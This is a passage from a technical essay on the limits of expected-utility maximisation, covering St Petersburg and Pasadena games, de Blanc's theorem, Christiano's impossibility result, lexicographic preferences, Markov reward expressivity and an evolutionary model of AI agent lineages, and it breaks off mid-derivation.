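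Letting the agent mix the two certain options does not always remove the problem. For example, the agent could be a committee of two, where one member values the egg at 10 and the album at 0, the other does the reverse, and both value the dollar at 1. On heads, a mixture is at least as good as the wager for both members only if it gives the egg with a probability of at least 0.9. On tails, that probability must be at most 0.1. As with the two menus, an agent that compares whole plans before the toss can still do better than the wager. It chooses the certain egg with the probability it assigns to heads, and the certain album otherwise. This plan gives the same chance of each prize as the wager and adds a dollar either way.

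## Worlds in which expected utility is undefined

Every policy in the hidden-number game had an expected utility, but none had the highest. In other environments, the weighted average that defines expected utility doesn't exist, so we can't use it to compare policies.

### St Petersburg and Pasadena

The oldest example is the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The first heads comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and pays $2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds $1 to her expected winnings. The game has no maximum length, so the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit. A player who values money in proportion to its amount should pay any price for a ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes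 Ian Hacking's estimate that few of us would pay even $25.

Bernoulli answered that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. This gives the game a finite value, but larger prizes can make the value infinite again. According to Wikipedia's *St. Petersburg paradox*, Karl Menger pointed out that for every unbounded utility function, there is a St Petersburg gamble whose prizes have utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on.

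*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows that calling the expected utility infinite doesn't give the ticket a fair price. The ticket is worth more than any finite sum, because a version that stops after n tosses is already worth n dollars. But the ticket always pays a finite sum, so keeping something worth more than every finite sum (true love is one of the paper's candidates) is sure to turn out better than swapping it for the ticket. Therefore no outcome is worth exactly as much as the ticket, whatever kind of infinite number we use for utilities.

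*Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek, 2004) introduced the Pasadena game, in which the player again tosses a coin until it lands heads, but gains alternate with losses. The sum for this game therefore doesn't move in a single direction, unlike a sum that grows without limit.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payout | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +$2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −$2 | −1/2 |
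| 3 | 1/8 | +$2.67 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −$4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +$6.40 | +1/5 |

If we add the contributions from the top down, the sum approaches 0.69. If we take two gains for every loss, as in 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 and so on, it approaches 1.04. The gains alone add up to infinity and the losses alone to minus infinity, so we can reach any total by choosing the order. Changing the order doesn't change the game. Nover and Hájek reject the idea that any order is privileged, including the order of the tosses, which may seem natural.

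Easwaran proposed valuing a single play of the game at its "weak expectation", which is about $0.69. Someone who plays many times will probably average close to this amount per game. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, objects that in a modified version of the game the weak expectation can be a very poor guide to what one play is worth.

The standard axioms don't determine a value for the Pasadena game either. Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, report a proof by Terrence Fine that any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games are consistent with those axioms. An agent could therefore value Pasadena above Altadena without violating them, even though Altadena dominates Pasadena because every payout is a dollar higher.

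### De Blanc's theorem

A player can decline an odd gamble. In the world that de Blanc describes, every available policy is one.

At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns a perception that depends only on the actions so far. A policy and an environment together therefore determine an infinite sequence of perceptions, and the utility function assigns a real number to each such sequence.

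The agent doesn't know which environment it faces. Its prior must satisfy two conditions:

- Every environment that a computer program can compute has a probability above zero.
- There is a computable rule that takes the number of a program in some fixed list and gives a positive lower bound on the probability of the environment it computes. For example, the bound for program i might be proportional to 2⁻ⁱ.

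The utility function must be unbounded in a way that a computer can verify. This means that for every m, there is a finite run of perceptions from which a program can verify that utility will be at least m, whatever follows. Suppose the perceptions are 0s and 1s, and utility is the number of 1s before the first 0 (or zero if no 0 ever comes). An agent that has seen 1, 1, 1, 0 is certain to get a utility of 3, and longer runs of 1s followed by a 0 guarantee higher utilities, without limit.

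If utility is unbounded in this way both above and below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. If it is unbounded only above, every policy's expected utility is either undefined or plus infinity.

The proof works because short programs can output enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before halting. No computable function f grows as fast as B. If one did, then f(n) + c would exceed B(n) for every n, for some constant c. But we could write a program that looks up its own place m in the list and outputs f(m) + c. B(m) would then be at least f(m) + c, which contradicts the assumption.

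We can build a "jackpot world" from each program that halts. The jackpot world first repeats every perception the agent has received so far. It then runs the program to get a number v, and shows the agent perceptions that guarantee a utility of at least v. Its description consists of some fixed instructions and the program's number, so we can compute a lower bound on its probability. B exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often. For infinitely many jackpot worlds, utility times probability is therefore at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

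Each jackpot world agrees with everything the agent has seen, so observation can't lower its probability. When utility is also unbounded below, similar worlds contribute infinitely many terms of −1 or less to the sum, and expected utility is undefined even if we allow infinite values.

The expected difference in utility between two policies can also be undefined. Taking the difference cancels jackpots that pay out whatever the agent does, but a small change to the construction makes some worlds pay the jackpot only after the action left and others only after right. If one policy goes left next and the other goes right, the first kind of world contributes infinitely many terms of at least 1 in favour of left, and the second kind does the same for right. These opposing terms have no well-defined sum.

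### What kind of claim it supports

With the utility function and the conditions on the prior fixed, no policy is a maximiser, so the universal claim is true. The existence claim is also true, at least when the hidden environments and the policies are computable and the policies don't randomise. Suppose a rival does better than some policy in one environment. The two policies act alike until some step, where they first differ. Another computable environment is identical up to that step and then swaps the perceptions the two policies receive, so the rival does worse there. Therefore no policy dominates any other, whereas in the game of naming the largest number every choice was dominated.

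The universal claim holds only if utility is unbounded in both directions. If utility is bounded below but not above, every policy's expected utility is plus infinity. All policies then tie, so each is a maximiser in the same trivial sense as under a constant utility function.

De Blanc assumes that utility depends only on perceptions, but warns that this may be "not-so-plausible". He compares it to assuming that people care about their perception of their family and friends, and not about the family and friends themselves. The proof needs this assumption so that a program can guarantee high utility by controlling what the agent sees. If the agent cares about her actual family, showing her a perfect film of their happiness may give her no utility.

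The theorem therefore does not cover most of what people say they value. De Blanc thinks it may extend to other domains. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished draft, sketches how. It assigns utility to whole universes and considers programs that hard-code all past observations and then create a universe whose value depends on a number m. Specifying m takes about log₂ m bits, so the prior falls only in proportion to 1/m, and the expected utility sum diverges if value grows with m. The argument is informal and requires that a program can create the valuable thing itself, which is plausible if, say, value depends on the number of happy beings and computed beings count.

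The result also applies only to utility functions with verifiable bounds. De Blanc gives an exception in which utility is the length of the shortest program that produces the perceptions. This function is unbounded, but a world with high utility needs a long program and so has a low probability, which keeps every expectation finite. No computable utility function is an exception of this kind. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proves for a one-step version of the problem that the expected utilities of a computable function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

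### Christiano's version in terms of preferences

A defender of unbounded utility might blame the arithmetic. Infinite sums misbehave, and perhaps an agent could rank these gambles sensibly without adding anything up. A newer edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the St Petersburg gamble involves no formal contradiction. Christiano, in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives one from preferences alone. He doesn't assume a utility function, or even that preferences are complete or transitive. Three conditions cannot hold together:

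- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an ordinary outcome O and an endless list of prizes P₁, P₂, P₃, …, each more than twice as good as the last. The agent prefers an even chance of O or P₁ to O, an even chance of O or P₂ to P₁, an even chance of O or P₃ to P₂, and so on.
- Dominance: if we replace every part of a gamble with something the agent prefers, it prefers the new gamble, even when the gamble has infinitely many parts.

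The proof uses a gamble G that gives O with probability 1/2, P₁ with probability 1/4, P₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. It then replaces each of these outcomes with a better one.

| Chance | G gives | Replace it with an even chance of |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | O | O or P₁ |
| 1/4 | P₁ | O or P₂ |
| 1/8 | P₂ | O or P₃ |
| 1/16 | P₃ | O or P₄ |

Dominance implies that the agent prefers the new gamble to G. But the new gamble gives O with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, P₁ with probability 1/4, P₂ with probability 1/8, and so on, so it is the same gamble as G. The agent therefore prefers G to itself, which Antisymmetry rules out.

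If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a much weaker form of Dominance is enough for a contradiction. It requires only that a mixture of gambles, each better than some fixed outcome, is itself better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Suppose a gamble has payoffs of +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair the first payoff with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, each pair is worse than nothing, since 0.5 − 0.75 and 1.125 − 1.6875 are both negative. The whole gamble is therefore worse than nothing. But if we set the first payoff aside and pair the second with the third, and so on, each pair is better than nothing. So is the first payoff, which makes the whole gamble better than nothing. The Pasadena problem arises in the same way, but here the agent has to violate a principle that is hard to doubt.

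### Bounding the utility function

The simplest remedy is to bound the utility function, which limits how good or bad any outcome can be. Its expectation is then defined under every ordinary prior, and the list of ever more valuable prizes in Christiano's proof must end. The bound need not change how the agent ranks outcomes, because a function such as the arctangent maps all real numbers into a finite interval and keeps their order.

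Bounding utility changes the agent's attitude to risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent whose situation is already worth 0.999 will never accept more than a 0.1% risk of falling to 0, however large the prize. Some people insist that their values are unbounded. One commenter on Christiano's post quotes a writer who loves life "without limit or upper bound" and holds that "the utility function is not up for grabs". Nover and Hájek also reject bounding utilities as an answer to their paradox.

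Bounded utility doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists, as the stopping game showed. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical agent with a prior over all computable environments, to utility functions over whole histories. It proves that a best policy exists when utility is continuous, meaning that two histories have nearly equal utility if they agree for long enough. With finitely many actions and perceptions, every continuous utility function is also bounded.

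The designer must also specify how to treat histories that end early. Some programs in AIXI's prior stop producing perceptions partway through, and no algorithm can filter them all out. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, and the weight halves at each later step. If missing steps are worth 0, always choosing action 1 is worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If each missing step were worth more than 1/2, action 2 would be better. The designer can treat the early ending as death and assign it a utility. Wyeth and Hutter think it just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance, in which case the agent's beliefs form a set of probability distributions.

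### Restricting the prior

One commenter on Christiano's post points out that we can instead keep unbounded utility and restrict the priors, admitting only gambles whose expected utility converges. Expected utility still converges for finite mixtures of these gambles, and for gambles updated on evidence that had positive probability. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms need only finite mixtures, so they don't force utility to be bounded.

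But the agent's beliefs must then depend on its values, because a world's probability has to shrink at least roughly as fast as its stakes grow, even when the world is simple to describe. If an agent's utility is the number of happy people, a world with 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ of them must have a prior probability of around one in that number or lower, even though it takes one sentence to describe. To raise that probability to even odds, the agent would have to see a prophet from that world correctly predict about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ coin tosses, so no evidence that anyone could gather would make it take the possibility seriously.

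Christiano objects that his own beliefs already resemble a St Petersburg gamble about the number of happy people, so a theory that excludes such beliefs excludes his actual situation. He thinks someone committed to unbounded utility would do better to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, which would also mean giving up expected utility.

### Giving up dominance

The remaining reply is to keep both the utilities and the priors and let Dominance fail for infinite mixtures. *Utility need not be bounded* takes a related approach, revising Savage's axioms, which imply that utility is bounded, to allow unbounded utility. The post admits St Petersburg gambles as "second-class citizens" but excludes from the start the version in which every other prize becomes a loss.

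A common way to drop Dominance is to treat all infinitely good gambles as incomparable. An agent that does this does not prefer to have the probability of every good outcome doubled. It also has no preference between a gamble with a 99% chance of a St Petersburg ticket and a 1% chance of a billion years of torture, and the same gamble with the percentages reversed.

Russell and Isaacs describe a problem that matters more for the debate about coherence. Their character Lin values money in proportion to its amount and holds a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger across town offers to trade her $100 and a ticket, B, for A. B is for a separate game with the same rules. The trip costs $50, and she prefers B with the remaining $50 to A, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the coin for B has already been tossed and that B pays $16. She still values A above any finite sum, so she goes home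 without trading, $50 poorer, as she would have after any other result.

Lin would have stayed at home if she had looked ahead, but in another version looking ahead costs her $50. The stranger will come to her, tell her how ticket A turned out, and offer her B in exchange for A and $100. Lin foresees that she will accept, whatever the result. She now thinks this trade is worse than keeping A and losing $50, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. She could have kept both her ticket and her money by meeting the stranger and refusing to trade.

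Lin violates Russell and Isaacs's Countable Sure Thing Principle. Roughly, the principle says that if an agent would prefer one option to another whichever of a possibly infinite list of events occurs, it should prefer that option before it finds out which one does. Lin prefers B given any result for A, and A given any result for B. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting the finite version of the principle, such as that new information shouldn't lead an agent to choose a dominated plan, support the infinite version equally well. Arntzenius and colleagues excused choosing a dominated option when every option is dominated, but this doesn't cover Lin, because staying at home was undominated.

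So an argument that defenders of maximisation use against other agents also applies to an agent with unbounded utility. In practice Lin is fairly safe, because nobody can sell her a ticket for a real St Petersburg gamble.

### The world or the utility function

A ticket's expected utility can be finite either because the seller's funds are limited or because the buyer's utility function is bounded. If a seller has 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, and promises to hand over all of it when the prize exceeds that amount, the ticket is worth $41 to a buyer who values money in proportion to its amount. A ticket from a seller with unlimited funds is also worth $41 to a buyer who values money the same way up to $1.1 trillion but gains nothing from any more.

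We can tell the two buyers apart by making the seller richer and changing nothing else. The first buyer's price then goes up, while the second's stays at $41. More generally, we could ask an expected utility maximiser to give up a sure good for a small chance of some prize. If for every chance, however small, there is a prize good enough for the agent to accept, the agent's utility is unbounded above. If at some chance no prize is good enough, its utility is bounded above. But nobody can offer every prize, and any finite set of choices among gambles with finitely many outcomes that fits an unbounded utility function also fits a bounded one. Behaviour alone can therefore never settle whether an agent's utility is bounded. If the agent has an explicit utility function, its designer can check.

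De Blanc's conditions concern what an agent thinks is possible, so an agent can meet them even in a finite universe. One of Christiano's commenters suggests that the part of the universe we can affect may hold only a finite amount of information, and so allow only finitely many outcomes. Any utility function over finitely many outcomes is bounded. But an agent in such a universe that gives every computable alternative some probability still has undefined expectations if its utility is unbounded.

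I think de Blanc's theorem is more an argument against unbounded utility functions than evidence of a kind of world where maximisers fail. If utility is bounded, every policy has a defined expected utility under the same prior and environments. To attribute the failure to the world, a critic would have to show that an agent there has good reason to value things without limit, and equally good reason not to rule out worlds with ever higher stakes.

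## Objectives that no single number can express

In de Blanc's world, every outcome has a utility but the averages don't exist. With some other preferences, an agent can rank all its options without cycles, yet no assignment of real-number utilities reproduces the ranking. A defender of utility functions can often find suitable numbers by describing the outcomes differently, so much of the dispute is about what may count as an outcome.

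### A ranking with too many levels

The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic example in 1954. Suppose a buyer scores cars for safety and for fuel economy, and each score can be any real number from 0 to 1. She prefers the safer car, however small the difference, and compares fuel economy only when two cars are equally safe. This ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. It is complete and transitive, but no utility function can represent it.

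To prove this, suppose there were such a function u. For each safety score s, the buyer prefers the most economical car, (s, 1), to the least economical one, (s, 0), so u(s, 0) is less than u(s, 1), and the two numbers bound an interval. If t is a higher safety score than s, she prefers even (t, 0) to (s, 1), so the whole interval for t lies above the interval for s. Every real number from 0 to 1 therefore has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap.

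Each interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. Since the intervals don't overlap, each one contains a different fraction. We can arrange all the fractions in one endless list, but we can't do this with the real numbers from 0 to 1. Given any list of them, we can write a decimal in 4s and 5s whose nth digit differs from the nth digit of the nth number, so it isn't on the list. There are therefore too few fractions for all the intervals, and u cannot exist.

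Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives the proof in this short form. Banerjee's *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (2018) extends it to rankings whose first criterion combines both scores. One of his examples, which no utility function represents, amounts to ranking pairs of incomes by their total and, when totals tie, by how evenly they are divided.

The proof depends on a continuum of safety levels. If safety came only in whole points from 0 to 100, then safety plus half of fuel economy would be a utility function for the buyer. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, prove that every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set has a utility function. Their example is a filmgoer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The cinema has 2,000 seats, so the numbers 1 to 2,000 are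 enough to represent this ranking. Real buyers read safety scores to a few decimal places, so we can learn little about real agents from Debreu's example alone.

### Refusing any risk of death

When an agent ranks gambles, probabilities can vary continuously, so three outcomes are enough to create an objective that no single number can express. An example is an agent that prefers gaining a million dollars to no change, prefers no change to death, and will not accept any added risk of death for any gain.

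The continuity axiom requires some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between no change and a gamble that gives the million with probability p and death otherwise. The agent prefers no change whenever p is below 1 and prefers the million when p is 1, so it is never indifferent. It therefore violates continuity and has no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function.

A numerical example gives the same result. If death has utility 0, no change 1 and the million 1.001, then a gamble with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death and otherwise the million has an expected utility of about 1.0009. This is more than the utility of no change, so the agent should take the gamble. Giving death a lower utility reduces the largest risk of death the agent should accept, but never to zero.

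A function that assigns numbers directly to gambles, without averaging over their outcomes, would fail too. Each gamble over the three outcomes has a chance of survival and, given survival, a chance of the million. The agent prefers the gamble with the higher chance of survival and uses the chance of the million only to break ties, as the car buyer does with safety and fuel economy.

The player in the hidden-number game who gave losing a utility of minus infinity also refused every risk. But with that utility, all gambles with some chance of death are tied, so the player would not care whether the chance was 1% or 99%, while the lexicographic agent would prefer 1%.

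Few people have such preferences, since anyone who drives across town for a better dinner accepts some risk of death. An agent that did have them would rarely use its second criterion, because two plans seldom carry exactly the same risk. If no two plans do, the agent maximises its chance of survival, and a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death fully describes its choices.

### A list in place of the number

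Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity, still has a kind of expected utility. Each outcome gets an ordered list of numbers. The agent averages each entry separately and compares the resulting lists by the first entry where they differ. This result depends on independence. *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, a note on lexicographic orders, points out that for rankings in general, even an endless list of real numbers may not be enough.

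In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) describe a case where two entries are enough. Under their Safety First axiom, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. If continuity holds among the safe gambles, each safe outcome gets the list (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility, and the disaster gets (−1, 0). A gamble's average first entry is then minus its probability of disaster.

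| Plan | Expected list | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of utility 0 or 10, no risk of disaster | (0, 5) | 1 |
| Utility 3 for certain | (0, 3) | 2 |
| Utility 100, with a 1% chance of disaster instead | (−0.01, 99) | 3 |

They then apply the idea to an agent that acts step by step in a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each step produces an event, and the agent has preferences over sequences of events. A further axiom, Memorylessness, requires that each event either leave the agent's ranking of all possible continuations unchanged or be terminal, meaning that the agent no longer cares what happens next.

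Together with Hausner's three axioms, this gives a formula for the value of an event e followed by a sequence τ:

u(e, then τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) u(τ)

Here r(e) is the event's own list of rewards, and Γ(e) is a matrix that acts as a discount factor. The matrix can rescale each entry of the later list and let higher-priority entries affect lower-priority ones, but not the reverse. Under Safety First, an agent counts a reward only if it avoids disaster afterwards. An agent that earns 5, then faces a 10% chance of disaster and can earn nothing more, has an expected list of (−0.1, 4.5).

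Shakerinava and colleagues prove that many finite processes of this kind have a best policy that never randomises, depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state. Ordinary decision processes have such a policy too. The proof assumes that the agent discounts every entry of the later list. The Safety First formula does not discount the later risk of disaster, so a long-running task of that sort needs a separate argument.

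In a known, finite world, a single number can often replace the list, as they acknowledge. Suppose the risks of any two unmixed policies are either equal or at least one in a million apart, and their second entries differ by at most 10. Then subtracting a little over 10 million for a disaster selects the same best policies as the list, so each of them is a maximiser in that world. But a new world with finer differences in risk would need a larger penalty, so no single penalty works in every world.

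An agent departs further from the standard axioms if it sets a limit on risk instead of giving safety absolute priority. Suppose it wants as much reward as possible with at most a 10% chance of disaster. Option S is safe and worth 4. Option D is worth 10 on average and has a 20% chance of disaster. The agent prefers S, because D breaks the limit. Suppose each option is then replaced by a fair coin flip between that option and a safe one worth nothing. The flip with S is worth 2 on average, while the flip with D is worth 5 and has exactly a 10% chance of disaster, so the agent's preference reverses, which violates independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows with a similar example that such limits can also violate continuity.

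This agent also gains from randomising. A coin toss between S and D is worth 7 and just meets the limit. The coin toss still maximises an ordinary expected utility if we subtract 30 for a disaster. But S, D and every mixture of them are then worth 4, so maximising that utility does not single out the coin toss.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Reinforcement learning usually restricts the number further by making the reward at each step Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal.

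Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask which tasks a designer can convey through Markov rewards alone. In the simplest case, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies tie for best and every other policy is strictly worse. They prove that no reward function can express some tasks. DeepMind (2021) gives the example of going all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise.

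Two states are enough for a proof. Suppose a driver uses one road every morning and another every evening. She can keep left or right on each, and her choice doesn't affect which road she drives next. The designer accepts keeping left on both roads or keeping right on both. (Abel and colleagues accept the two policies that take different actions in the two states, which is the same problem with the labels swapped in one state.)

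Let m be the total discounted reward from the morning road and e the total from the evening road, with a subscript for the side she keeps to. Since her choices don't affect how often she uses each road, the totals simply add:

| Morning | Evening | Value | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | m_L + e_L | Yes |
| Right | Right | m_R + e_R | Yes |
| Left | Right | m_L + e_R | No |
| Right | Left | m_R + e_L | No |

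The values of the two accepted policies add up to m_L + m_R + e_L + e_R, and so do the values of the two rejected policies. If both accepted policies have the highest possible value V, the rejected policies' values must also add up to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so both equal V. Any reward that makes both accepted policies optimal therefore makes the rejected ones optimal too.

Allowing the accepted policies to differ in value doesn't help. If every accepted policy had a higher value than every rejected one, the accepted policies' values would have a larger sum, but the two sums are equal. The looser standard does help with some other tasks. For example, if the designer accepts every policy except keeping right on both roads, a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right on each road puts the rejected policy last, although no reward makes the other three tie for best.

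*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if we can define it by listing the permitted actions in each state and allowing every combination of them. Such a list cannot make the permitted choice in one state depend on the choice made in another. It also cannot require randomising, so no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

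These tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting of several small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the policies within a set became less alike. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a Markov reward expressing a given task or shows that none exists.

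But the agents in this result still maximise utility. A driver who always keeps left maximises a reward for keeping left, and a designer who chooses that reward will get acceptable driving. The designer cannot, however, leave the choice of side to the driver, which matters if, say, the designer doesn't yet know which side the other traffic uses.

### Letting the reward depend on the past

The designer can express the original task by rewarding the driver each evening if she keeps to the side she used that morning. Both accepted policies then earn the full reward, and both rejected ones earn nothing.

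Bowling and colleagues show that a sum of step-by-step rewards can express any preferences over finite histories that satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Such preferences have a utility function u, and the reward for taking step t after history h can be the change in u, which is u(h followed by t) − u(h). When we add up these rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one.

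The difficulty is practical, because 20 choices between two actions produce more than a million possible histories, and an agent may be unable to store or evaluate them. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for studying Markov rewards. The driver, though, only has to remember which side she took that morning. If the evening state includes that, the reward is Markov again.

Dewey's construction also used histories, and it fitted every policy. The driver's reward is different because the designer can write it down without knowing what the driver will do, and it excludes some of her policies. Including the past in the outcomes makes the theory empty only if the utilities can be chosen to fit whatever the agent does.

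Bowling and colleagues also show that a Markov reward exists for a preference over histories exactly when the preference satisfies the four standard axioms and one further condition. For each possible step t, there must be a discount factor γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, if t comes first, the agent's preference for any continuation A over any continuation B is γ(t) times as strong as it was without t. Because γ(t) is never negative, a step can weaken or erase a preference but cannot reverse it. The driver's task violates this condition because the better side in the evening is whichever side the driver kept to in the morning, so changing the morning's side reverses the evening preference.

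They also give the example of an agent that dislikes variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a further 0 or 1. It ranks policies by their average total minus a multiple of the variance. If that multiple is large enough, it chooses the opposite of what it received, so its total is always 1. A Markov reward cannot express this if the state leaves out the first payment. But this agent is poor evidence against maximisation, because if more is better, its policy is dominated by always choosing 1, which gives a total of 1 when the first payment is 0 and 2 when it is 1.

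### Paying the predictor

Counterfactual mugging is a puzzle in which the value of an act depends on a prediction. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $50. On heads, it gives the agent $1 million only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
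|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $1,000,000 | −$50 | $499,975 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that could choose its policy before the toss would choose to pay. After the toss is set aside, it prefers keeping its $50 (N) to paying it (P). But it prefers an even chance of P or the heads branch (M) to an even chance of N or M. This seems to violate independence, because mixing M equally into both options reverses the agent's preference.

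But M differs between the two sides, because it stands for the predictor's rule, which yields $1 million for an agent that pays and nothing for one that refuses. The agent is therefore choosing between a certain $0 and an even chance of losing $50 or gaining $1 million. These options have no common part, so independence doesn't apply, and an agent that values money in proportion to its amount chooses to pay by ordinary expected utility. Redescribing the choice this way doesn't weaken the theory, because the outcomes are still sums of money.

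But it doesn't justify paying after the coin has landed tails, when the agent gives up $50 and gets nothing back. For paying to maximise expected utility then, the outcomes must include what would have happened on heads, so that losing $50 as an agent who would have won a million can be better than keeping the money. That is a much larger change, because if a utility function can assign any value to what would have happened, an observer can explain paying and refusing equally well.

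The puzzle also weakens the argument for independence. A player can escape Yudkowsky's money pump for Allais preferences by choosing before the toss and sticking to her choice. An agent that judges whole plans, as it does when it pays the predictor, already acts this way, so it can keep its Allais preferences. Some critics of utility theory conclude that the arguments for independence assume that agents stop caring about branches they have ruled out, and that an agent which plans well has no reason to stop caring about them.

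Defenders can answer that such an agent makes only one choice, so it has no other choice to be inconsistent with. The geometry behind the complete class theorem supports them. Suppose the world is finite, and the agent can randomise and ranks all the outcomes. Suppose also that it never picks a plan when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some level. Its plan then maximises expected utility for some utility function that respects its ranking. But that function may differ between worlds, as it must between the two Allais choices.

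### Values on events instead of worlds

So far, each outcome has been a complete description of everything the agent cares about. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, argues that an agent can have coherent expectations about how good things are without a utility function on complete worlds.

He objects to the view that the utility function must be defined over possible universes as our best physics describes them. An agent that cares about human welfare would have to translate welfare into arrangements of quantum fields, and translate it again whenever physical theory changed. He also objects to requiring that the agent can compute the function. Suppose a button is available at every step, and a world has utility 1 if someone ever presses it and 0 if nobody does. No algorithm can compute this utility from the history as it unfolds, because someone may still press the button later,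 however long it has gone unpressed.

Demski prefers a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed. It assigns a probability and a value, called desirability, directly to events such as "it rains" or "I take the umbrella". If A and B cannot both happen, and at least one has a probability above zero, the desirability of "A or B" is their average weighted by probability:

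D(A or B) = [P(A) D(A) + P(B) D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

If morning rain has probability 0.2 and desirability 1, and afternoon rain has probability 0.4 and desirability 4, then rain at either time has desirability (0.2 + 1.6) / 0.6 = 3. The agent can keep dividing these events by the hour, by the minute and so on, without ever having to reach a complete world. It chooses the act with the highest desirability.

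This framework can handle the button in some cases. Suppose the chance that nobody ever presses it is 1/2, the chance of a first press at step 1 is 1/4, at step 2 it is 1/8, and so on. If nobody has pressed it in the first n steps, the chance that somebody eventually will is 1/(2ⁿ + 1). This chance is the desirability of the event that nobody presses it in the first n steps, and it is easy to compute even though the utility of a whole history is not.

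With other beliefs, the desirabilities are uncomputable too. Suppose a random process picks a computer program at the start, and a machine presses the button at step n if the program halts at that step. The probability of any finite run of steps is computable. But the desirability of the whole situation is the probability that a random program eventually halts, which no algorithm can compute to arbitrary accuracy.

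The framework also leaves most of the problem about physics unsolved. An agent can value "my friends are well" without mentioning particles, but it still needs a language for describing such events and a rule for carrying over their desirabilities when it adopts a new theory of what friends are made of.

Mathematicians can often recover a utility function on complete worlds anyway. If probability and probability multiplied by desirability are both countably additive, the Radon-Nikodym theorem gives a function on worlds whose average over each event of positive probability equals that event's desirability. The agent may be unable to compute this function and need never use it, but it still chooses an act that maximises the function's expected value conditional on the act.

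## Populations and groups: which unit does the maximising

The constructions so far each concern a single agent. When an agent exists in many copies, or several agents decide together, a utility function may fit the group's behaviour but not its members', or the reverse.

### Copies that share one fate

*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) describes a population in which each individual chooses once in its life between two actions, *a* and *b*, and its offspring inherit its way of choosing. In 60% of generations, *a* yields three offspring and *b* yields none, and in the other 40% the yields are reversed. Everyone in a generation faces the same conditions. An individual that is certain to choose *a* has more expected offspring than one that might choose *b*. But a population made up only of individuals certain to choose *a* dies out in the first generation that favours *b*.

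*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the model to AI. Its population, called a lineage, consists of copies of one AI agent. Each copy chooses between completing its task and obeying a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. For example, an assistant might send a document or withhold it. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces m new copies, and the others produce none. The model also assumes that generations are independent and that the lineage is so large that random choices by its copies average out exactly.

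Let m be 2, and let the environment reward the task in 80% of generations and conduct in 20%. If a share f of the copies takes the task action, the lineage's size is multiplied by 2f in a task generation and by 2(1 − f) in a conduct generation. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

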